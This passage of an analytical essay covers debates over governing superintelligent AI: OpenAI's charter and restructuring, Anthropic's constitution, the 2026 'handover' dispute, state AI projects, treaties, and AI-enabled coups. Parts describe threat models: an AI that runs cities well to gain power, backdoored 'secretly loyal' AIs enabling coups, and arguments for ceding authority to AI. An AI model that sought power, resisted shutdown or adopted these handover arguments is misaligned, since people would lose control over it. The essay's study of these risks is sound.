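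OpenAI also promises to stay at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It therefore has to develop AI as fast as it can until it stops competing. The last promises concern cooperation with other institutions, and include a warning that OpenAI will probably publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grow. The charter does not cover what happens once AGI exists and the company has used its influence well, including whether an AI may then run a ministry and who could remove it.

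Some of OpenAI's founders later started rival companies. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

### An AI chief executive and an international inspector

In *How to Build AGI?*, a clip from a 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Sutskever described a government he would like, in which humanity would be the board of a company and the AGI its chief executive. The people of each city or country would vote on what their own AI should do, and the AI would do it. Fridman added that the board can always fire the chief executive, and Sutskever agreed that people could press a reset button.

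Real people vote in this picture, which CEV does not require, and no single AI rules the world. If the votes are binding and the button works, people keep the final say. Sutskever was confident that developers could build AIs that want humans to control them, and he compared this to parents' wish to help their children. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because parents also control their children, for example by deciding when a four-year-old goes to bed. He also didn't say what would happen if a city's AI and its country's AI had opposite instructions about, for instance, using the same reservoir.

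A board's power to fire a chief executive can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. An AI that ran a country's hospitals and power stations would have more leverage than Altman did, even without threatening anyone.

Six months before that episode, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed outside control of AI development in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They suggested that governments set up a joint project, or that developers agree to limit how much AI could improve each year. They also expected the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),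 which inspects nuclear sites. The new body could inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, demand audits, and restrict how widely a system was used.

In 2003, Hibbard had proposed inspectors and a threshold of computing power, while Yudkowsky doubted that any regulation would help. Now three people who were building the technology wanted something similar to Hibbard's proposal. They did not want to stop superintelligence altogether, because this would take "something like a global surveillance regime". But an agency that limited the yearly rate of progress would need much of the same surveillance, at least of large data centres.

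Altman and his colleagues wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but wrote, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with one. The company had a fairly detailed plan for inspecting computers, but almost no plan for how several billion people would give them instructions. It was honest about this, but it left most of the political question unanswered.

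By July 2026 Altman's proposed agency had become an international forum under American leadership. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says the forum would certify countries as well as companies, and use access to markets and the best models to make them comply. A country that relied on AI for its hospitals and its army would find it hard to refuse the forum's terms. Hassabis proposed a milder body, funded by the industry and overseen by the US government, that would start with voluntary tests. Critics of such plans fear that the largest companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow.

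### What survived the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, compares the old and new arrangements.

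| Question | 2019 to October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI once it exists? | The non-profit | The company, though the non-profit can block a release on safety grounds |
| Who gets profits above a cap? | The non-profit | No cap remains; the non-profit received 26% of the company |
| Must OpenAI stop and help a safer project? | Yes, under the charter | Yes, under the charter, but not under the certificate that legally binds the company |

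The second row matters most for who rules. OpenAI once explicitly reserved AGI for the non-profit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, so the non-profit could have decided not to sell it. That arrangement addressed the fear of a dictatorship, though vaguely, but it no longer exists. The power to block a release is closer to what Altman promised Musk in November 2015, when he planned to require the board's consent for any technology that might endanger humanity.

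The non-profit also chooses the company's directors, but when the restructuring took effect, the two boards had all but one member in common, so the directors were largely choosing themselves. The non-profit will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this gives the non-profit, which is the safety committee's parent, a reason to prefer speed.

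OpenAI has shortened its official mission too. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared its tax filings and found that the 2024 version was a single sentence that did not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The attorneys general partly addressed this concern by making the company adopt the charter, which does cover safety, as its guide to carrying out the mission.

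In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a few companies will hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold power in a decentralised way. He preferred the second, and wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further, but he did not repeat the promise to stop and assist. He also reserved the right to change the principles.

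According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman discussed with the White House that July how to build tools for slowing AI development, and wanted the government to decide whether to use them. In 2018 OpenAI had promised to do the stopping itself. There is a good argument for the change, since if one company stops, another may simply overtake it. But a government with these tools and the most obedient AI might be the dictatorship that the founders feared.

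Ball (2026) takes up this danger in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published on an OpenAI blog, though he writes for himself and not the company. Rulers have always had to bargain with the soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers they need. If machines do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce the revenue, rulers may no longer need anybody's consent. People could go on voting and still lose their power. Ball wants human institutions to keep directing world affairs and no company to control the basic structure of society, and his new team's task is to work out how to achieve this.

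### Meta's personal AIs and Microsoft's off switch

Ball does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone can easily harm millions is also badly balanced. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, leans further towards spreading it. In July 2026 he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments. A year earlier he had contrasted it with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on handouts.

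In Zuckerberg's vision, a farmer or a shopkeeper would have their own AI, and nobody would have to appoint a ruler. This would fill the gap in Christiano's argument, which covers only people who already own something. But a billion personal AIs running in one company's data centres would not be independent of that company. If Meta adjusted how they discussed an election, it could influence more voters in an afternoon than any newspaper ever has. If Meta instead released the models for people to run on their own machines, it could no longer adjust them, but it also couldn't recall one that somebody was using to design a plague. Yudkowsky's earlier argument about one aggressor among many would then apply again.

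Suleyman, who had set up DeepMind's health panel, joined Microsoft in 2024 and the next year began to describe the company's goal as "humanist superintelligence". In September 2026 Microsoft drafted a code of conduct for its models that puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing tasks. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must accept being switched off and must give up on a task it can't finish without breaking the rules.

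This is the clearest commitment any of these companies has made to keeping an AI's power reversible, and it would rule out a sovereign that resists correction. It does not settle which humans are in control when they disagree, as in a constitutional crisis. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, and planned for a revised version to guide its work from 2027. Its customers will then find out how often they lose a sale because the model gives up on a task, and whether a rival's model would have completed it.

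## Anthropic and the 2026 dispute over ceding decisions to AI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left and, in 2021, founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In November 2026 a news report described a common view inside Anthropic that people should hand some authority to superintelligent AI. Amodei, whose company had gone public about a week earlier, denied that he wanted this. Both sides of the dispute could quote what he and Anthropic had already published on the subject.

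### Two essays by Amodei

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined AI compressing a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by building quickly and keeping advanced chips from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* describes the possible result as the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. That would be close to Bostrom's singleton, with elected governments in charge and using AI as a tool. People outside the coalition might get its medicines without having a vote in it.

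Amodei also asked how people would live once AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than they could. He was unsure, but one possibility he offered was that AI systems would run the economy and give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement that would ultimately derive from human values. This would let the AIs make social policy, for example by paying a retired bus driver to run a chess club but not to organise protests against them. Whether they would also be governing depends on whether voters could change the rules, which Amodei did not settle.

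*All Watched Over* (2026) is a post on the blog of Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI. It compares these AIs to parents who decide how to reward and punish their children, and describes this as rather close to a benevolent dictator. The post adds that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's best-known phrase for advanced AI, needs a ruler, which could be the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself.

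In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it. He described an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do 50 million years of human work in a year.

One of the main risks the essay describes is that such an AI develops goals nobody intended and takes power for itself. Another is that a government or company uses an obedient AI to seize power, with automated weapons, surveillance and propaganda. Amodei worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, but his list also included democracies and AI companies, and he admitted that it was awkward for him to name AI companies. He proposed strict export controls on chips and legal limits on surveillance. In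 2024 he had wanted democracies to have the strongest AI, and now he was also looking for ways to stop them from using it against their own citizens.

Amodei said less against the race itself. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats commercial competition as a force of nature, when it is a choice that leaders like him make. This is a fair complaint about someone who runs one of the leading companies, though he could answer that the other companies would keep racing without him.

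### What Anthropic tells Claude about power

In January 2026 Anthropic also published a constitution for Claude, a document used in training that describes the character and priorities the company wants the model to have. For now, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of even its own ethical judgement. Claude may argue with its overseers and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie to them, sabotage their work, copy itself out of their reach, or resist being retrained or shut down. For example, if Claude were sure that a shutdown would ruin a vaccine trial, it should explain this and then shut down.

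Anthropic's reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it. The company accepts that a well-meaning Claude will therefore sometimes submit when resistance would have been better.

The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many soldiers and officials whom a would-be dictator needs, and who may refuse. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold the winner to account, and whether the bid is made openly. Anthropic is trying to train Claude to refuse as a disobedient general would, a safeguard that Scott Alexander's Gardener would have made unnecessary.

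Anthropic expects to let AIs do more by themselves as trust in them grows. It regards giving them power that people could not take back as a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution, and wants to avoid it for now wherever possible. This rules out a sovereign AI today but leaves open a future one. Anthropic did not say what evidence would be enough or who would decide. It recognised that people might give AIs irrevocable power by accident. A model's good behaviour is not much protection against that, as in the flood-defence republic, where the AI never resisted anyone.

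### Ball's "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies the future of institutions, thinks much of the industry already expects AI to rule. He made this argument in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 and adapted it for OpenAI's website the next month. Ball notes in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball believes many people reason that AI will exceed human abilities, become better than people at running companies and governing bodies, and so take over more and more of both. This argument doesn't require anyone to want that outcome. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," Ball said, not because they agree that it is good.

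Being better at a job doesn't by itself get anyone appointed to it, so the reasoning also has to explain why people would hand decisions to an AI. Competition could be one reason. Suppose one shipping company lets an AI set its prices and routes, while a rival's directors insist on discussing every change at a monthly meeting. If the first company keeps winning customers, the directors will have to give in or go out of business, whatever they think about human control. Countries may face similar pressure from one another. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI regardless of their original goal.

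Ball told his audience that he despised the consensus. He argued that its adherents have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He said he would change his mind if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, in which case "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

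The unemployment figures are good evidence against a rapid collapse of human work, but they are less useful for judging who makes the decisions. For example, a minister who signs whatever the software drafts is still employed. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more functions, would expect such jobs to last for some time.

The size of the consensus is hard to know because, as Ball argues, the people in it rarely discuss it. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she heard an employee of a large AI company predict permanent rule by an AI God, which he hoped would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative and feared extinction more. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found such resignation common. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed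 AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. The estimate is one newcomer's impression, and it covers only people who support a handover. The number who expect one, as Ball describes, should be higher.

People who are resigned in this way can help to bring about the outcome they expect. An engineer who is sure that AI will run the ministries has little reason to spend a year designing a ministry in which people can still overrule the AI. Ball complained that the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future".

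### The Axios report and the replies

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, responded to an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics without naming the company. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who also did not name Anthropic, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. If curing cancer meant losing all control and voice, he said, that was "a terrible sales pitch".

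On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and it doesn't give the number of employees who held this view. It also describes a slide from several years ago that came to light in a lawsuit. The slide presented a "utopia ruled by god in a box" as the future the company hoped for. This shows that somebody at the company once used the phrase, but not whether the author was serious or whether Amodei approved.

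Amodei's own words are better evidence, but they are mixed. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AIs would lead research groups and give orders to human scientists. But Mills also quotes him as expecting "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even though an AI would decide better. That is inconsistent with believing that the best decision-maker should always rule.

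Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He argued that Axios had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its report and pointed out that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. Anthropic's spokesperson had told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

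The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has also disowned the silent consensus. Outsiders disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. The commentator Mowshowitz (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026) found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, and objected that people obviously give AIs some decisions already, such as when they let Claude write a program. Williams thought support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and found much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Both could be right, because a chief executive may sincerely reject an idea that many of his colleagues accept.

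Each side had a commercial interest in its position. Anthropic had just listed its shares and could hardly promote AI as a replacement for the elected governments whose contracts it wanted. Its distinction between governing and completing tasks also leaves all its products on the acceptable side. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and gains if customers think Anthropic wants to give up human control. Mowshowitz took the "top AI executives" in the Axios report to be largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. Ball works at OpenAI, and the decision to write *All Watched Over* followed a discussion with Altman. Meta promises everyone a personal superintelligence, so a warning against one central AI suits it.

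Mills reports that some AI leaders were also privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it would feed a public backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control without changing what they built. The accusation is largely fair, since Wang and Altman gave up nothing by making their statements. Neither announced that his company would automate less. The same test applies to Amodei, though he did acknowledge that companies may have to slow or stop some uses of AI, including those that threaten severe job losses.

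### Is the best driver entitled to drive?

Supporters of a handover usually begin with self-driving cars. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If AI drivers would prevent 80% of those deaths, insisting on human drivers leads to nearly a million avoidable deaths a year. Mills describes the general argument that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone else.

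The argument is strong for cars, partly because people can check it. Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles. If AI cars cover about 300 million miles without a death, people can be 95% confident that the cars are no worse, and a large fleet could drive that far in about a year. Evidence about an AI ruler could not be gathered this quickly. People would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to be equally confident that its chance of making a catastrophic decision was below 1% a year. They could try the AI in 300 cities at once, but copies of one model might share a flaw that appears only when they command an army. A power-seeking AI would also have good reason to run the cities well, so that people would give it more power.

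Car passengers also choose where they are going. Nearly everyone agrees that a good journey ends without a crash, but much of politics is about which goals to pursue. Even if an AI could predict perfectly what would happen if a town built houses on its last meadow, residents who want homes and those who want the meadow could accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do.

Amodei argued that even if everybody agreed on the goals and trusted the AI to reach them, its competence would not be enough to justify letting it rule. He compared machine rule to autocracy, which may also make decisions faster, and said that speed does not justify giving up self-determination. The philosopher David Estlund calls the view that expertise entitles someone to rule the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon may know far better than you do whether you need an operation, but that does not entitle the surgeon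 to operate without your consent.

Defenders of a handover can find a better argument in the work of another philosopher, Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people who follow it do what they have good reason to do more reliably than if they decided for themselves. Pilots obey air traffic control on roughly these grounds, although none of them voted for it. By the same argument, an AI far wiser than any parliament could be a legitimate ruler. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, such as, probably, choosing whom to marry. The dispute over a handover is then largely about whether this exception also covers self-government.

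Amodei evidently thinks that keeping decisions in human hands is often worth a worse result. A parent whose child died because voters rejected an AI's health budget might disagree. But giving the AI a job under a law that people can repeal would provide most of the benefit without settling that question. If the AI is as good as its supporters expect, voters will have plenty of reasons to renew the law. Keeping the power to repeal it would do harm mainly when voters made a serious mistake, and that power is the only protection if the mistake was to trust the AI. Better results can therefore justify giving an AI many jobs, but they are a poor reason to make the arrangement permanent.

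Alexander would go further. In a 2026 essay that Teslo quotes, he wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They might ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists "God" as the last of five visions of handing control to AI, after "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". Judging by their names, these visions would give AI very different amounts of power. A night watchman would presumably keep the peace and leave everything else to people, much like Yudkowsky's Sysop.

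Teslo doubted that anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough, and did not see how most people would get to consent. A referendum could supply some consent, but a vote to install the "God" version would also bind people not yet born, whereas ordinary elections let them vote later.

### Where a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for a car or a cancer drug, but it is less clear for an AI that processes asylum claims. The AI completes each claim as a task from beginning to end, but if no official or court can reverse its decisions, it also determines who may live in the country. The size of the task matters less than whether somebody can still reject the result. Even an AI that distributed a whole country's income could count as administering benefits rather than governing, as long as parliament could change its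 instructions and people knew enough to do so.

Building the next AI is another task of this kind, because whoever builds it helps decide its goals. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AIs that create their own successors, and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. The Straits Times points out that he did not say what the limits should be. Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next. Engineers can still direct and review that work, but they have to understand it well enough to notice problems.

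OpenAI proposed a limit of its own on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the thresholds would be a real constraint if an outsider judged the safeguards, though Downes would probably be right if OpenAI judged its own.

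Amodei has also written about legislation. His new essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", sets out five things an AI law should include, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197*. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, but that none of them has a stable alternative. In his view, the only way to avoid a handover or something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. Barak has at least sketched another approach, in which aligned AIs monitor the rest and stay ahead of them. According to Mowshowitz, even that would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

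OpenAI's proposal mentions perplexity as a possible yardstick. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text, and a score of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A cap based on perplexity might slow the growth of AI's abilities, but it would not limit AI's authority, because a model that helps students with their essays could have the same score as one that sets a country's interest rates.

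## Routes taken up late: state projects, treaties, coups and gradual delegation

Companies might not be the ones to build superintelligence, and it might come to rule without anyone deciding whether it should, although the executives who argued about a handover in November 2026 mostly assumed otherwise. A government could take over development, or several governments could forbid it. A small group could use AI to seize a country, or institutions could come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody could overrule it. Writers on AI risk had mentioned all four possibilities by 2011 but rarely developed any of them until much later.

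### State projects

Hibbard had wanted a government to run the only large AI project, as a safety measure. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman considered what would happen if several governments competed. Some people at Yudkowsky's institute, which Shulman worked with, expected regulation to fail because countries would undercut one another, as they had with nuclear weapons. Shulman asked how far that comparison held.

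Two years later Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described how a country might benefit from an "AI Manhattan Project". They expected the advantage to come from faster research rather than better drones, because a country that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. If AI made research 100 times faster, for example, a country with a six-month lead could gain fifty years of new technology before its rival began, and might then be able to disarm the rival safely. Shulman and Armstrong also saw that a race would favor whoever worried least about accidents.

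The idea of a state project circulated in Silicon Valley for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), and reached a much wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he compares Washington's view of AI to the country's view of Covid in February 2020, when almost nobody took the virus seriously, a few weeks before Congress began spending trillions of dollars on it. He expects a similar jolt around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI hacks something important or the public learns how thoroughly China has infiltrated the AI laboratories. In his scenario, the companies then merge more or less voluntarily, possibly through contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site by 2027 or 2028, and they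 have superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner offers this mainly as a prediction, but he also defends it. He argues that a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the American government without the help of the company's staff, because AIs would have replaced most of them, whereas a democratic government has courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. The weakness in this argument is that AIs could replace the generals too, leaving a president in charge of the Project as free of restraint as the chief executive. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the Project's key officials and that allied democracies should join it. These measures would help as long as the president still had to listen to the Senate and the allies.

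In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. As of December 2026 the leading American companies are still separate businesses, and Aschenbrenner's prediction has up to two years left to come true.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) objected that rivals would interfere with such a project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran a company that supplied data for training AI. They imagined a compound in the American desert, full of chips and easy to see by satellite. China would be in danger whether or not the Americans kept control of their AI, so it would have good reason to sabotage the project. The United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. They named this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the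 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that begins with spying. Next come insiders or hackers who secretly sabotage a training run, then open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or electricity, then physical attacks on the data centre, and finally a wider conflict. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and rivals could attack it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres built far from cities, and they want each side to know in advance what the other would treat as a provocation.

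Deterrence by sabotage seems less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but no instrument can measure how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, especially when it doesn't release its best models. Covert sabotage is also a flawed threat because training runs often fail on their own. This hides the saboteur, but a government that blames faulty chips has no new reason to fear its rival.

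The three writers are more convincing about why a race would be reckless. During the original Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the maximum acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials afraid of losing to a rival would accept a risk of 10% or more that their AI escapes control, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

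### Treaties

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the idea that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, which might otherwise lead officials to accept such odds. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman point out that if both are true, a race could also start a war, end in a loss of control, or undermine democracy in the country that wins.

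They call the result a trust dilemma, which differs from a prisoner's dilemma in the payoff for racing alone. Suppose two countries each score 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 3, because its AI may escape, and the other scores 0. Each country then does better by holding back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lone racer would score more than 4, so each country would race whatever it expected the other to do. Inspections are therefore especially valuable in a trust dilemma, because each side will hold back once it is confident that the other will.

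Hibbard had proposed treaties and inspectors in 2003. Shulman and Armstrong thought in 2011 that an AI treaty would be worth more than a nuclear one but harder to verify. Bombs require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI seemed to need only skilled researchers and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both across whole countries. A country that cheated successfully might also become too strong to punish. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if the first advanced AIs caused no disaster, whoever controlled them could use them to enforce safety rules on everybody afterwards.

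Bostrom put enforcement at the centre of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anybody could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. As an extreme way to police such a world, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AIs would interpret the recordings and send suspicious ones to human officers.

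In some scenarios, a treaty could lead to machine rule because strict enforcement requires more monitoring than people can do, so AIs do it. In Bostrom's example, a human still decides whether to send the police, but sees only what the AI selects. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that read a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival has broken the rules, so that neither country learns the other's secrets. But a country can't check the verdict on its rival without seeing those secrets. If a reported violation leads to a cyberattack, the inspector has more influence over war and peace than most ministers do. The treaty AI in *AI 2027* has even greater powers.

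Hendrycks and colleagues had little faith in a voluntary pause, because armies want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter arrangement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track the chips that make them possible.

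The two governments have not gone nearly that far. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

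The Chinese phrase would rule out a sovereign AI that people cannot switch off, and "always" would seem to rule out an irreversible handover too. But the phrase does not specify which people must have control, or how much. The ministers in the flood-defence republic, who sign whatever the software drafts, could claim to meet the standard, and so could a dictator whose army is made up entirely of obedient machines.

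### Coups

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about the danger of permanent totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that also contained Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Shulman and Armstrong mentioned in one sentence that a country might use a monopoly on advanced AI to establish such a regime. This danger became a main subject in 2025 with "AI-Enabled Coups", a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

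Coups normally need many helpers. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how plotters get them. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so each one tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers would prefer the old government, because those soldiers do not know that they agree with each other.

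The new rulers also need the country to keep functioning. Davidson describes a coup in Ghana after which discontent became so widespread that the soldiers returned power to a more democratic government. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator has a similar problem and usually moves slowly, as in Venezuela, filling the courts and parliament with loyalists while offering supporters an ideology to believe in.

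AI could remove these limits in two ways. A president with sole use of the best AI could use it to out-plan every opponent. Loyal AIs could also replace the people who might refuse to help. American soldiers are strongly attached to the Constitution and expect one another to be, but Davidson thinks it might be legal under current law to program military robots to obey the president alone. Machines that did the work of a whole society would make a case like Ghana's much less likely.

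If an illegal order has to pass through 100 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI replace those officials, either all will obey or all will refuse. A government that trained its AIs to refuse illegal orders could therefore be very hard to overthrow, but this protection would depend entirely on the training.

Someone could also seize power by tampering with the AIs a state relies on. A company might sell an army AIs that are secretly loyal to the company's head. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, warn of "snap coups", in which an engineer or a hacker plants a backdoor in a superintelligence that the state already relies on. Even AIs that nobody has tampered with may help whoever moves first if they stay out of politics. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10%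 of the AIs were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

A successful coup of this kind would at first put a person in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, doubts that this would last, because the plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power and could not easily use people to control the AIs during the coup. A misaligned AI could then keep power for itself. If it handed over power as promised, that would at least be a sign that somebody had aligned it.

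Past dictatorships have all ended eventually, so the other question is whether this one would. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2022, considers the usual causes: other countries invade or set a tempting example, rulers die, new technologies change people's values, and supporters rebel. Under a world government, there would be no other countries. AIs do not age, though this may matter less than it seems, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if nobody aged. Once AIs run the army and the police, a rebellion by human supporters could no longer bring the regime down.

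The regime would also have to preserve its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing them in many places, in AI minds that could judge new situations, and settling doubtful cases by majority vote among copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of error, three copies reach the wrong majority about 0.03% of the time, and five about 0.001%. Voting would not correct a flaw that all the copies share. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about preventing the goals from drifting than about storing information, but they still think AI could keep an institution with no serious rival stable for millions of years. They add that stability might also protect good things. For instance, an institution could make everything permanent except what people vote to change.

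### Gradual delegation

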